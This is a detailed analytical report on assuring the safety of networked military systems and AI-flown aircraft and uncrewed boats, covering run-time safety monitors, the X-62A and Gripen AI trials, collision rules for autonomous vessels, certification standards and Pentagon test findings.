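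*Emulating China's Systems Confrontation Warfare Concept for U.S. Army Training* (2025), published by the US Army's training command, TRADOC, suggests that the PLA would likely attack command posts first, then advanced weapons, support systems and morale. The PLA may find command posts by their electronic signatures, which is another reason for a flagship to stay silent. A US Army explainer on APAN, a military information-sharing site, also lists operations against enemy leaders' understanding of the situation. A false track could mislead them even if every link stayed up.

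Russia reached a similar conclusion by another route. NDU Press (2021) traces Russian thinking partly to *Future War*, by the theorists Makhmut Gareev and Vladimir Slipchenko, which foreshadowed reforms to counter advanced Western technology. Russia has since invested in cyber warfare, electronic warfare and disinformation, and in coordinating them. The Washington think tank CNAS (2021) describes the two countries' theories as "distinct but similar". It says both countries aim to keep a war local and limited, and would attack space systems, computer networks, radio links and physical nodes to degrade information and disrupt command.

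Most of this evidence is American analysis of foreign doctrine, so it is better evidence of what the two countries intend than of what they could do. The theory also assumes, as Wuthnow notes, that the attacker's own system keeps working. Its prediction of paralysis is most convincing for a force that can't act without its network. CNAS's *The Pentagon needs a plan to get punched in the mouth* (2021) warns that attacks on command systems could turn American strengths into weaknesses.

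### How much independence is enough?

In the earlier three-craft example, central planning produced a plan worth 23, while a simple auction among the craft produced one worth 18. Suppose that when the links fail, the crews follow an outdated central plan worth only 10. If the links are down for a fraction p of the time, central planning yields 23(1 − p) + 10p on average, which beats the auction only when p is below about 38%. A group that plans centrally while connected and switches to the auction when the links fail would do better than either, averaging 23(1 − p) + 18p.

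The main drawback of that mixed approach is the preparation it requires, since crews have to practise both methods and every craft has to recognise when to switch. If the destroyer's half switches while the frigate's half keeps waiting for the central plan, they may leave the same gaps as in the trawler example. CNAS argued in September 2021 that the Pentagon should treat disruption as normal and connect "enough sensors to enough shooters" instead of every sensor to every shooter.

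Exercises so far support letting uncrewed boats handle simple tasks on their own. Burgess (2026), in *HavocAI USVs With SAIC Routers Escort Army Ship in Exercises*, reports that six uncrewed boats surrounded an Army support vessel and responded to an approaching boat by themselves. The account comes from the manufacturer's chief executive, and the demonstration didn't test a lost link. The Starlink outage accidentally tested that, and about two dozen boats stopped working at the same time.

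None of these trials split a mixed group without warning and then made it reconcile its tasks, tracks and orders. In October 2026 the Navy set up a centre in Virginia to test uncrewed systems and write tactics for them, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Gives Unmanned Systems Their Own Warfighting Development Center*. The centre would be an obvious place to organise such a trial.

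## How is AI that flies or steers one craft shown to be safe?

Engineers can't yet check a learned controller as thoroughly as ordinary flight software, so they mostly make a craft safe by limiting what the AI can do. A simple, verified program takes over before the craft breaks a limit, and in flight trials a pilot can switch the AI off. Limiting the AI works well for hazards that engineers can define exactly, such as hitting the ground. It works less well at sea, where the collision rules depend on judgement, and it doesn't show that the AI's decisions are good.

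### How engineers check ordinary flight software

The main standard for software in civil aircraft is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in 2011. Its requirements depend on how much harm a failure could do. Developers have to meet 71 objectives at level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, and 26 at level D, where the effect would be minor.

Much of the work is keeping written links between what the software should do, the code and the tests. A requirement such as "warn the pilot below the minimum height" is linked to more detailed requirements, then to particular lines of code, then to tests of those lines. A reviewer can follow the links in either direction to find gaps, such as a requirement with no test, or code that matches no requirement and so might do something nobody asked for.

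Level A also requires testers to show that each condition in a decision can change the result by itself. Suppose a program should order a pull-up only if the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system is on and the pilot has not overridden it. Four tests are enough: one in which all three conditions hold, and three in which only one fails, a different one each time. If the programmer forgot about the override, the test in which the pilot overrides the system would reveal it.

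Regulators want catastrophic failures in airliners to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly enough hours to measure that, so regulators use the DO-178C standard to judge how carefully the developers built and tested the software.

### Why a neural network doesn't fit

A neural network's code is mostly a loop that multiplies inputs by weights, which are numbers set during training, and adds up the results. A single test image can run almost every line of this code, so testing every line reveals very little. A reviewer also cannot trace a requirement such as "detect small boats" to a specific part of the network, because no particular weight carries it out. If engineers retrain the network to fix one mistake, many weights may change, and earlier test results may no longer hold.

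The requirement is also hard to write. Nobody can define in pixels what every small boat looks like, which is why engineers used training examples instead of rules. Those examples in effect become the requirement, so if they include no boats in fog, the requirement omits that case without the omission being documented anywhere.

Mathematical proof can help when engineers can state exactly what the AI should do. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of small neural networks designed to help uncrewed aircraft avoid collisions. Each network had only five inputs, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so the researchers could define a dangerous situation in numbers. A camera supplies millions of inputs, and faster proof methods won't help much until someone can specify what to prove about a network that uses them.

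### Letting a simple program overrule a complex one

Run-time assurance avoids the need to prove that the learned controller is right. Engineers verify a much simpler monitor and a backup controller, which together repeat these steps many times a second:

1. The learned controller proposes a command, such as a steeper dive.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be at the next check if it followed the command.
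3. The monitor works out whether the backup could still save the aircraft from there.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the backup takes over and flies a manoeuvre that engineers have already verified.
5. The learned controller gets control back once the danger has passed.

The third step matters most because an aircraft can be flying normally and already be too low to recover. The monitor therefore has to check whether an escape will remain possible. Let S be the set of situations from which the backup can keep the aircraft safe. If the flight starts in S and the monitor blocks every command that would take the aircraft out of S, the aircraft stays safe whatever the learned controller proposes. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the prediction, so engineers have to allow for sensor errors and wind.

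Suppose a jet is flying at 250 metres per second in a 30-degree dive, losing 125 metres of height every second. The backup manoeuvre is a 5 g pull-up. Gravity offsets about 1 g of that, and the remaining 4 g bends the flight path into an arc with a radius of v²/(4g), or about 1,600 metres. The jet loses 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°), or about 215 metres, as it levels out on that arc. Rolling upright and building up the pull might take another second, in which the jet loses 125 metres more. With a 50-metre margin for errors, the backup has to take over at about 390 metres. At 500 metres the monitor would still let the AI fly, but if the dive continued, the backup would take over less than a second later.

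A larger margin makes a crash less likely, but it also makes the backup interrupt flights that were never in danger. A large margin could make the mission impossible for a jet that has to fly low to avoid radar. ASTM International, another standards body, has published F3269, a standard for designing such systems that allows any kind of complex controller.

### The system that pulls F-16s up

The best evidence for this approach comes from a system that protects human pilots, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It continually compares an aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot.

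The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. AFRL gives no date for this count, so the current total may be higher. In an earlier article, AFRL reported 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved. Auto GCAS entered service on F-16s in 2014 and on the F-35 in 2019.

AFRL attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to pilots flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of all F-16 deaths. That is a forecast, but Auto GCAS has already saved pilots. *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* (Jackman, 2016) describes a case in which a warning would have been useless because the pilot couldn't respond.

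Auto GCAS needs no action from the pilot, but the pilot can override it, according to Defence Blog. The override makes sense when the pilot can see something the map lacks. If AI is flying, designers should not give it the same override, because the monitor would then depend on the judgement of the controller it is meant to check.

### What a monitor can't catch

A monitor can enforce only the limits that engineers have put into numbers, and a manoeuvre can stay within all of them and still be a mistake. For example, if an uncrewed jet escorting a tanker turned away at a safe height, speed and distance from every other aircraft, the monitor would not intervene, even though the tanker would be left undefended.

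The backup manoeuvre can be a tactical mistake. A jet flying at 100 metres is below the horizon of a ship's radar 80 kilometres away. If the jet pulls up to avoid a hill and climbs above about 220 metres, the radar can detect it, which may expose it to a missile. Engineers could add the radar's coverage to the monitor's limits, but they would need to know the enemy ship's position, which is far less reliable than a map of hills.

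Limits can also conflict. If the ground is close below and another aircraft is close above, the monitor needs an escape that avoids both, and two separate monitors might order opposite manoeuvres. AFRL has worked on a single system to avoid both air and ground collisions, which is better than using two systems that can conflict. A monitor is also only as reliable as its data, so a position error can make it fail to detect a real hill or steer away from one that isn't there.

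### AI dogfights in the X-62A

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so that software can fly it and make it handle like other aircraft. In 2023, under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, it became the first jet in which AI fought a crewed F-16 at close range in the air over Edwards Air Force Base (DARPA, *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace*, 2024).

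Kohler (2024) reports in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team went from installing the first AI agents to a dogfight in less than a year. Over 21 flights, it changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, nearly 5,000 per flight. The team started with defensive manoeuvres before moving to head-on attacks, in which the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

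The X-62A carried safety pilots who could disengage the AI independently, but they never had to during the dogfights. If 1,200 miles per hour was the jets' closing speed, they would have covered those last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. A pilot can't do much in that time, so the gradual build-up probably contributed more to safety than the ability to disengage the AI.

DARPA said the AI also broke none of the training rules that protect pilots in practice combat, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. The European's *US Air Force Reveals First AI vs Human Dogfight* reports that DARPA would not reveal who won. The winner matters less in a safety test, because an AI could win by flying recklessly.

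These results are good evidence that a careful team can test AI in a crewed fighter without an accident. They don't show that any one version of the AI is safe, because there were only 21 flights and the software kept changing between them. According to AFRL, engineers could swap AI programs on board in minutes, and pilots sometimes flew tests for two research programmes within hours. Breaking Defense reported that a team could improve its software, reload it and fly again the same day. Developers couldn't work at this pace if each version first had to meet DO-178C, so the safety of these flights depended on the pilots and the limits around the AI.

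Later tests gave the AI harder tasks. In a project called Have Remy, it flew manoeuvres to evade missiles. Army Recognition reports that test-pilot students helped define the threats and evaluate the AI's behaviour. In April 2026 the X-62A made 27 AI-controlled intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026), which supplied the infrared sensor. Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that the target was a T-38 jet. The AI used live sensor data, which can be late or wrong in ways that a simulator's designers didn't foresee.

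A parallel project that month, HAVE HOLIDAYS, combined run-time assurance with AI. The U.S. Air Force says it tested "enhanced safety rules" that stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users. The AI came from an outside company, so the project was closer to how an air force might buy autonomy in future. Public accounts don't include how often the rules had to correct the AI. That number would be useful because an AI that needs correcting on every flight isn't ready for service, even if every flight ends safely.

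### Centaur in the Gripen E

In Sweden, AI has flown a standard fighter type rather than a special research aircraft. Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, controlled a Saab Gripen E over the Baltic Sea in three flights between 28 May and 3 June 2025. Sweden's defence procurement agency paid for the programme.

The tests covered combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can't see. According to Helsing (2025), once the pilot switched Centaur on, it had full control of the combat manoeuvres. The pilot could take control back at any time. Centaur also signalled to the pilot when to fire simulated weapons, so the test didn't give the AI authority to launch a missile.

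By the third flight, Centaur was flying against a crewed Gripen D. ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025) reports that the team varied the starting distance, speed and angle, and sometimes cut off the data from command and control. Cutting off the data was a sensible test, because both fighters normally had help from a radar aircraft and an enemy could jam the link to it. But neither Saab nor Helsing published how many of the simulated fights Centaur won, or how it performed without the data, so Helsing's description of Centaur's abilities as "human-level" remains a manufacturer's claim.

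Saab says it didn't need an experimental aircraft or a military test range. One reason is that it designed the Gripen E to keep tactical software separate from the software that keeps the aircraft flying, so a new agent can request a turn but can't change the flight-control software.

In the dogfight trials, the main job of the X-62A's safety pilots was to watch the AI and stop it if necessary. Saab wants Centaur to give a working pilot "free brain power" for other things, according to TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025). People watch automation less closely when they have other work, so the ability to take back control is a weaker safeguard in service than it was in the trials. Evidence from test pilots who expected trouble may therefore overstate how well that safeguard will work.

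Showing that such AI is safe will soon be a practical problem. By November 2026 Saab had flown a Gripen E under the control of its own AI agent, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems* reports that the company expects its agents to enter operational testing or use within months.

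### Why good seamanship is hard to program

A ship has no manoeuvre as dependable as an aircraft's pull-up. It may need more than a kilometre to stop, and if it stops in a busy channel, it becomes an obstacle to other traffic. Avoiding a collision also depends on what the other ship does, so both need to follow rules that let each predict the other's movements.

Those rules are the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREGs), which apply to warships as well as merchant ships. Some are easy to program. Suppose a USV is heading north at 20 knots while a ferry heads west at the same speed, and both are 4 kilometres from the point where their paths cross. They will collide in about six and a half minutes. The ferry is on the USV's starboard (right) side, so the USV has to keep out of the way.

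If the ferry comes from the port (left) side instead, the ferry should give way, and the USV has to hold its course and speed. The USV may act once it becomes "apparent" that the ferry isn't doing enough, and must act once the ferry can no longer avoid a collision alone. A programmer has to turn "apparent" into a distance or a time. If the USV turns when the two are 3 kilometres apart, the ferry may still make a late turn into the same water. If the USV waits until they are 500 metres apart, it has about 34 seconds left.

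The regulations also require a "safe speed", action in "ample time" and attention to good seamanship, without defining these in numbers. They require a captain to depart from the rules when necessary to avoid immediate danger. Most of the steering rules deal with two vessels, so with three ships nearby, the USV might have to hold its course for one and turn for another. An experienced officer might notice that a fishing boat is about to haul in its nets, or guess from a yacht's wandering course that nobody is paying attention.

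Engineers can choose fixed thresholds, which make a vessel predictable but sometimes clumsy. They can also train a model on records of how real ships behaved, but those records contain many routine crossings and few near-collisions, and they also include bad habits. A run-time monitor could enforce a minimum distance from other ships, but in a crowded strait there may be no manoeuvre that keeps that distance.

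Human crews also fail to avoid collisions. In 2017, the destroyers USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. The McCain's crew were confused about which console controlled the steering. Adding a person who can take over from the software doesn't help if there is similar confusion about which of them is steering.

Uncrewed boats have had accidents in US Navy trials off California. In August 2025 Reuters reported that one boat had stalled during a test in July, and that another had hit the stalled boat's side, gone over its deck and landed in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. Weeks before that collision, a support boat was towing an uncrewed BlackSea vessel when it suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the sea, but he survived.

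Reuters attributed the accidents to software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software. Neither accident involved a subtle judgement about seamanship, so the Navy can remove some of the risk with ordinary engineering. For example, a simple interlock could prevent a boat from speeding up while under tow.

### The new code for autonomous ships

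In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a common safety code for civil autonomous ships, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code. It took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), a mandatory version is planned by July 2030 and would enter into force in January 2032.

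The code covers cargo ships and excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. The full text, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), keeps a human master responsible for the ship at all times. The master may work from a control centre ashore if nobody is on board, but should be on the ship if anyone else is. Several masters can take turns during a voyage, though only one is in charge at a time.

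Each ship should have an operational envelope, a description of the areas, weather, traffic and connections in which it can operate safely. If it leaves the envelope, it should enter a fallback state chosen in advance, such as holding position. The fallback has to protect both that ship and others. Some ships may need more than one fallback, because drifting may be acceptable in an empty test area but not in a shipping lane.

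The IMO also expects a simple, immediate override for the navigation software, independent of the software itself. The people in charge should have "ample time" to understand the situation before they take over. If a control centre approved for one ship takes on a second, the authorities may need to review the approval.

The code is much less specific about how to prove any of this. A ship should be as safe as a conventional one, but the code sets no accident rate to meet. The ship should also follow the collision regulations, but the code doesn't define a test for good seamanship. Software should be explainable "for all decision-making processes", which would be very difficult to achieve for a large neural network if an inspector took it literally. The IMO wants several years of experience before it makes the code binding, and these provisions need that experience most.

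A navy could adopt the code's ideas voluntarily, but its envelopes would be harder to write because an enemy will try to push a warship out of whatever conditions its designers assumed.

### Civil and military routes to approval

Civil aviation regulators are trying to extend the approach of DO-178C to learned models. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second version of its guidance on machine learning in March 2024. It covers AI that assists people or works with them, but not the most autonomous kinds. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which treats the training data as part of the design. Developers define the conditions in which the model will operate, show that their data represent those conditions and keep the test data separate from the training data. They also check that the finished model behaves the same way on the aircraft's computer.

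The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been writing a more detailed process, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. It would give a company and its regulator an agreed list of evidence, much as DO-178C does for ordinary software.

Armed forces approve their own aircraft. In the United States, MIL-HDBK-516C lists the airworthiness criteria, and MIL-STD-882E governs how programmes assess and accept safety risks. MIL-STD-882E puts software that can act without any chance of intervention in its most serious control category. Software that an independent safety mechanism has time to stop goes in the next category down, which gives developers a formal reason to add a run-time monitor.

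In Britain, those responsible for a military aircraft have to maintain a safety case, a type of assurance case that gives a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In November 2024 the Ministry of Defence added JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI. It requires named senior officers to be responsible for AI and covers a system from planning to disposal. An aircraft with AI on board has to satisfy both the directive and the airworthiness rules.

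| Document | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | Conventional aircraft software | In use; regulators accept it |
| ASTM F3269 | Run-time assurance for aircraft | Published; voluntary |
| EASA guidance | Machine learning that assists or works with people | Not binding; EASA began consulting on formal provisions in November 2025 |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Machine learning in aviation | Still a draft in 2025 |
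| MIL-HDBK-516C and MIL-STD-882E | US military airworthiness and system safety | In use |
| JSP 936 | AI across UK defence | In force since November 2024 |
| MASS Code | Autonomous cargo ships | In effect since July 2026; voluntary |

The biggest practical difference between military and civil approval is that armed forces can knowingly accept a risk. A civil regulator protects passengers who can't judge an aircraft's software for themselves. A military authority can restrict an unproven aircraft to an empty range, and a senior official can formally accept a serious hazard because going without the aircraft would also be dangerous. This let the X-62A fly before there was a standard for its AI. But the service accepting the risk also wants the aircraft, so an independent safety authority needs the power to refuse.

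The civil documents do not yet cover systems trained the way Centaur was. The SAE and EUROCAE draft starts with models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed. Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, in simulated fights against versions of itself, so there is no set of correct answers for an inspector to check the model against. A developer could freeze the model before each flight and test it in thousands of new simulated fights, but the inspector would then have to decide whether the simulator was realistic enough.

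## Why is the whole network harder to assure than its parts?

A network can fail even when every ship, aircraft and program in it works as designed, because the danger often comes from how they affect one another. Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible configurations, and new software arrives before they have gathered much evidence about the old version. Engineers have proposed several remedies, and each helps with part of the problem. The Pentagon's testers lack the data to judge several networked systems already in use.

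### How safe parts can make an unsafe network

Suppose ten aircraft each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting their position badly wrong during a mission. If the failures are independent, all ten will almost never fail on the same mission. If the cause is a fault in navigation software that they all use, all ten will fail together about once in 1,000 missions. An engineer who examined any one aircraft would find the same 1 in 1,000 chance in both cases.

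Two systems can also interpret the same message differently. A ship might label each track with the time its radar measured it, while an aircraft's software treats the label as the time the ship sent it. If the ship sends the track four seconds after measuring it, a jet flying at 250 metres per second will appear a kilometre from its true position. Fallback rules can conflict too. One type of uncrewed jet might climb to 6,000 metres and fly home when it loses its link, while another circles at 6,000 metres. Each rule is safe alone, but jamming would trigger both at once and send both types to the same altitude.

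Even on a single ship, dependencies between systems can go unnoticed for years. Before the US Navy simulated weapon damage aboard the carrier USS Gerald R. Ford in January 2025, checks revealed that some auxiliary systems depended on one another in a way nobody had known about, according to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026). The Navy had owned the ship since 2017. One shipyard built the Ford to one design, whereas a network connects craft from many builders and often has no overall designer.

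Automated systems can also drive one another to extremes. Suppose an area is four aircraft short, and the software at a command post is set to correct the whole shortage at each update. If several posts respond without knowing about one another's orders, this happens:

| Command posts responding | Start | After 1 update | After 2 updates | After 3 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 short | Correct | Correct | Correct |
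| Two | 4 short | 4 too many | 4 short | 4 too many |
| Three | 4 short | 8 too many | 16 short | 32 too many |

If n posts each correct a fraction k of the gap, every update multiplies the gap by 1 − nk, so the gap shrinks only if nk is between 0 and 2. Software with k = 1 closes the gap in one update when it runs at a single post. With two posts, the gap reverses at each update without shrinking, and with three it also doubles in size each time. In practice the posts would run out of aircraft and crews would complain, but the aircraft might burn a lot of fuel first.

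Something similar has happened in financial markets. US regulators found that during the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, high-frequency trading firms traded more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Their programs were mostly trading the same contracts among themselves as prices fell.

The network's safety also depends on how carefully crews check the tasks it issues. Suppose it issues a dangerous task once in 1,000 missions and crews catch nine out of ten of these, so one gets through every 10,000 missions. If crews check less carefully after months of good tasks and catch only half, one gets through every 2,000 missions, although nobody has changed any software. A run-time monitor on each craft would stop only the tasks that break one of its safety limits.

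### Counting the combinations

Ten craft with three software versions each can form 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. Testing each combination for an hour, without a break, would take almost seven years. The craft also have 45 possible links between pairs. If each link can be up or down, there are 2⁴⁵, about 35 trillion, link states for every combination of software. These figures leave out missions, weather and allies' systems.

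Mixed versions are normal even within one type of aircraft. By the end of September 2025, US forces had received 812 F-35s, and Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 F-35s with newer hardware called TR-3. DOT&E reports that, to make the TR-3 aircraft more stable, the programme disabled some combat capabilities that older F-35s already had. If coordinating software is designed as if newer jets can do everything older ones can, it would therefore assign them tasks they can't perform.

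Testers can learn something useful without trying all 59,049 combinations. There are 405 ways to pair a version on one craft with a version on another, and 15 well-chosen tests can include every pairing. In 2004 Rick Kuhn and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology found that most of the software failures they studied were triggered by a single condition or by two together, and none needed more than six. Testing pairs can therefore find many problems with few tests. It can still miss a problem that needs three nodes, such as the runaway corrections by three command posts, and passing a test once is weak evidence that rare failures won't occur.

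### What a clean record proves

If each mission has a probability p of failure, the chance of completing n independent missions without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, which is the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 missions without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 missions without a failure, or about 47,000 missions with one failure. A force that ran 20 missions a day would need more than four years to complete 30,000.

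The missions also have to resemble the ones that matter. If the enemy jams the network on one mission in 100, then 30,000 missions without a failure include only about 300 with jamming. The 30,000 missions support a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 missions overall. Under jamming, when a failure may do the most harm, they support a claim of only fewer than 1 in 100.

The calculation also assumes that the network stays the same. If each of ten craft gets new software four times a year, on different dates, the network changes about every nine days. At 20 missions a day, it completes about 180 missions in each configuration, enough to show only that the configuration's failure rate is below about 1.7%. Four updates a year is realistic. The Air Force has tested new releases of its cloud-based air defence software quarterly since June 2023, according to DOT&E. The Navy's MQ-4C Triton, a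 large surveillance drone, received more than 20 software updates after entering service in 2023, or roughly one every six or seven weeks, the Navy's programme office says in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

Older evidence still has some value after an update. If engineers change only the colours on a map and can show that the rest of the program is the same, most earlier results still apply. Far fewer may apply after they retrain a neural network. Engineers therefore need configuration control, which means recording exactly which software, settings and data each node uses, who approved each change and which tests were repeated.

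The network could check this record whenever a node joins. The strictest rule would be to refuse every untested combination, but that might exclude an allied frigate during a battle because its crew had just fixed a radar fault. The network could instead accept the frigate's tracks, mark them as coming from an untested combination and require a person to approve any task based on them. Delaying updates would keep the configuration stable for longer but leave known security flaws open.

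### How far simulation helps

A simulator can run a million missions much faster than a fleet can run 300. Suppose the network never fails in a million simulated missions, and the simulator correctly predicts the results of all 300 live missions that testers compare it with. By the rule of three, the simulator could still be wrong about as many as 1% of missions, so the real failure rate could be close to 1%. To rule that out, testers would need more live comparisons, not more simulated missions.

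Testers can learn more from each live mission by comparing detailed measurements, such as radar detection range, as well as the final result. Simulation is also good for finding faults and choosing which combinations to test live. A fault that appears in a simulator may be real even if the simulator is too crude to estimate how often it would occur.

DOT&E calls validating simulations with live data a critical need and wants to collect more of that data from exercises. In fiscal year 2025, it rejected one test plan and one overall test strategy because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* asks for a joint simulation of the sensors, weapons and command networks of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Missile Defense Agency. It also asks for a simulator for autonomous craft that can include their real hardware and software. The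 Pentagon ended funding for an end-to-end simulation of missile defence in fiscal 2024, although DOT&E describes missile defence as a system of systems that relies on its elements working together.

Mixing simulation with live exercises can make limited flying time more useful. Test ranges can insert simulated threats into the data link of a real aircraft, so that its crew and software respond to more enemies than the range could provide. This tests what happens after a track appears on the network, but not whether a radar would have detected the object. The ranges are also too small. DOT&E says modern weapons, American and foreign, can reach far beyond the airspace available for testing them.

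### What testers and auditors found in 2025 and 2026

The Cooperative Engagement Capability, which has shared radar data between ships since the 1990s, shows how quickly test results go out of date. An older test summary, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, reports that the ship version passed an operational evaluation in 2001. The Navy has since connected it to three ship combat systems, each with its own combination of sensors. DOT&E says it has too little data to judge whether any of the three current versions is effective.

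The Navy tried to collect some of the missing data in March 2025, when the cruiser USS Chosin tracked targets in a network with the destroyer USS Mustin. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard the Chosin shortened the test. Maintenance and other demands on the Ford prevented the tests planned for that ship. DOT&E's earlier summary, *Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC)*, reported that the Navy expected to finish testing all three versions in fiscal 2025 and 2026. The Navy now expects to finish in 2028. Because of these delays, it is relying on experience in service and on tests of earlier versions, though the delays are not evidence that the network works badly.

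Newer command systems have similar gaps. The Air Force's operations centres, which plan and direct air campaigns, are replacing older software with Block 20, and some centres have both. The Air Force fielded parts of Block 20 before any operational testing. In February 2025 it tested one centre's defences against hackers, but the team couldn't collect usable data on Block 20, even though the centre had the software. DOT&E therefore can't judge the cyber security of Block 20, either alone or combined with the older software.

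The Air Force's contribution to CJADC2, the Advanced Battle Management System, is a collection of separate programmes. Only the cloud-based air defence software underwent operational testing in fiscal 2025. Its main assessment took place in September 2025, a year late because the software had not been ready. DOT&E judged the test adequate for deciding whether to accept the software into service, but the test covered only that part of the larger system. DOT&E had too little data for even a preliminary view of US Cyber Command's linked cyber systems as a whole.

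The Navy fielded five new configurations of the Triton drone after July 2023 without testing their effectiveness in operational conditions, and DOT&E says any effects of the changes on the drone's imagery mission "are not known". GAO also reports that the Pentagon's inspector general found unresolved faults that could prevent some missions. The Navy replies that the Triton largely met its monthly mission requirements over the past year. That is useful evidence of how the drone performs on routine patrols, but weaker evidence of how it would perform against jamming.

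DOT&E refused to accept flights by an early prototype of the MQ-25, the Navy's uncrewed tanker, as enough evidence to start production. The prototype had a different fuel system and communications network, and Boeing had flown it from a ground station that the fleet won't use. The first production-type aircraft flew in April 2026, and the Navy received approval to start production the next month. The Navy doesn't plan to finish cybersecurity testing until October 2028.

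The Navy's medium uncrewed surface vessels (USVs) are at an earlier stage. The Navy wants industry to have up to 65 available for lease by fiscal 2031, and the programme will rely at first on commercial software. Companies will have to pass tests of autonomy and performance before the Navy will consider their vessels, but testing each company's vessel separately won't show how several types behave together around a carrier. GAO found no documented plan for the integrated prototype testing it recommends. Officials told GAO in January 2026 that their cyber security plans were still drafts and that they expected approval by January 2028.

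Neither DOT&E's annual report nor GAO's assessment has a chapter on collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), so most public evidence about them comes from the Air Force and the manufacturers. The Air Force has begun to involve the people who will use them. MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise* relays the service's description of a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, away from the usual flight-test setting. Defence Industry Europe reports that an experimental unit at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew the Fury alongside professional testers to refine tactics and procedures. Such exercises can reveal awkward procedures early, but a few days of flying can't establish how often a rare failure occurs.

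Britain has no close equivalent of DOT&E's annual public report on individual weapons. The National Audit Office examines defence spending, and the Defence Safety Authority regulates safety inside the Ministry of Defence. Outsiders will therefore find it harder to follow the testing of the "digital targeting web", a network the British government wants to deliver in 2027 to link sensors and weapons.

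The Pentagon has also reduced the staff who do this work. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and end its contractor support. DOT&E now plans to study where recent cuts across the wider testing workforce have left gaps in expertise. Most of the weapon programmes GAO surveyed also reported problems with their acquisition workforce, and most were not replacing people who had left.

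DOT&E also plans to rewrite its testing policy and combine the usually separate tests by companies, developers and military users. This could save time and expose faults while they are still cheap to fix. But the MQ-25 prototype shows the risk of relying on tests that a company designed for another purpose, and a smaller DOT&E will have less time to notice when that happens.

### Making the parts agree

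One remedy is a common interface such as A-GRA, the standard for mission autonomy described in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026). Another is DARPA's STITCHES, a government-owned tool. Engineers describe each system's messages, and STITCHES generates software that translates between them, so older systems can join the network without adopting a new standard.

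Both approaches mainly ensure that messages arrive in a usable form, but a message can have the right format and still carry a time that the receiver misinterprets. Translation adds another risk, because a small error in one description could spread to every connection that uses it. Government ownership at least lets investigators examine the translation software without a company's permission.

An assurance case for the whole network would address the meaning of the data that nodes exchange as well as its format. Engineers would write down each node's guarantees and its assumptions about the others. For a frigate, one guarantee might be that its reported position is accurate to 50 metres as long as satellite navigation is working. For an uncrewed helicopter, one assumption might be that the frigate's reported position is accurate to 100 metres. The guarantee satisfies the assumption until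 someone interferes with the satellite signal, so the case would also require the network to monitor whether satellite navigation is working.

These lists can include only interactions that somebody has thought of, and an ally may refuse to reveal the limits of a secret radar. An assurance case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that its long record meant it was safe. Long service could encourage the same assumption about a network, even after most of its software has changed.

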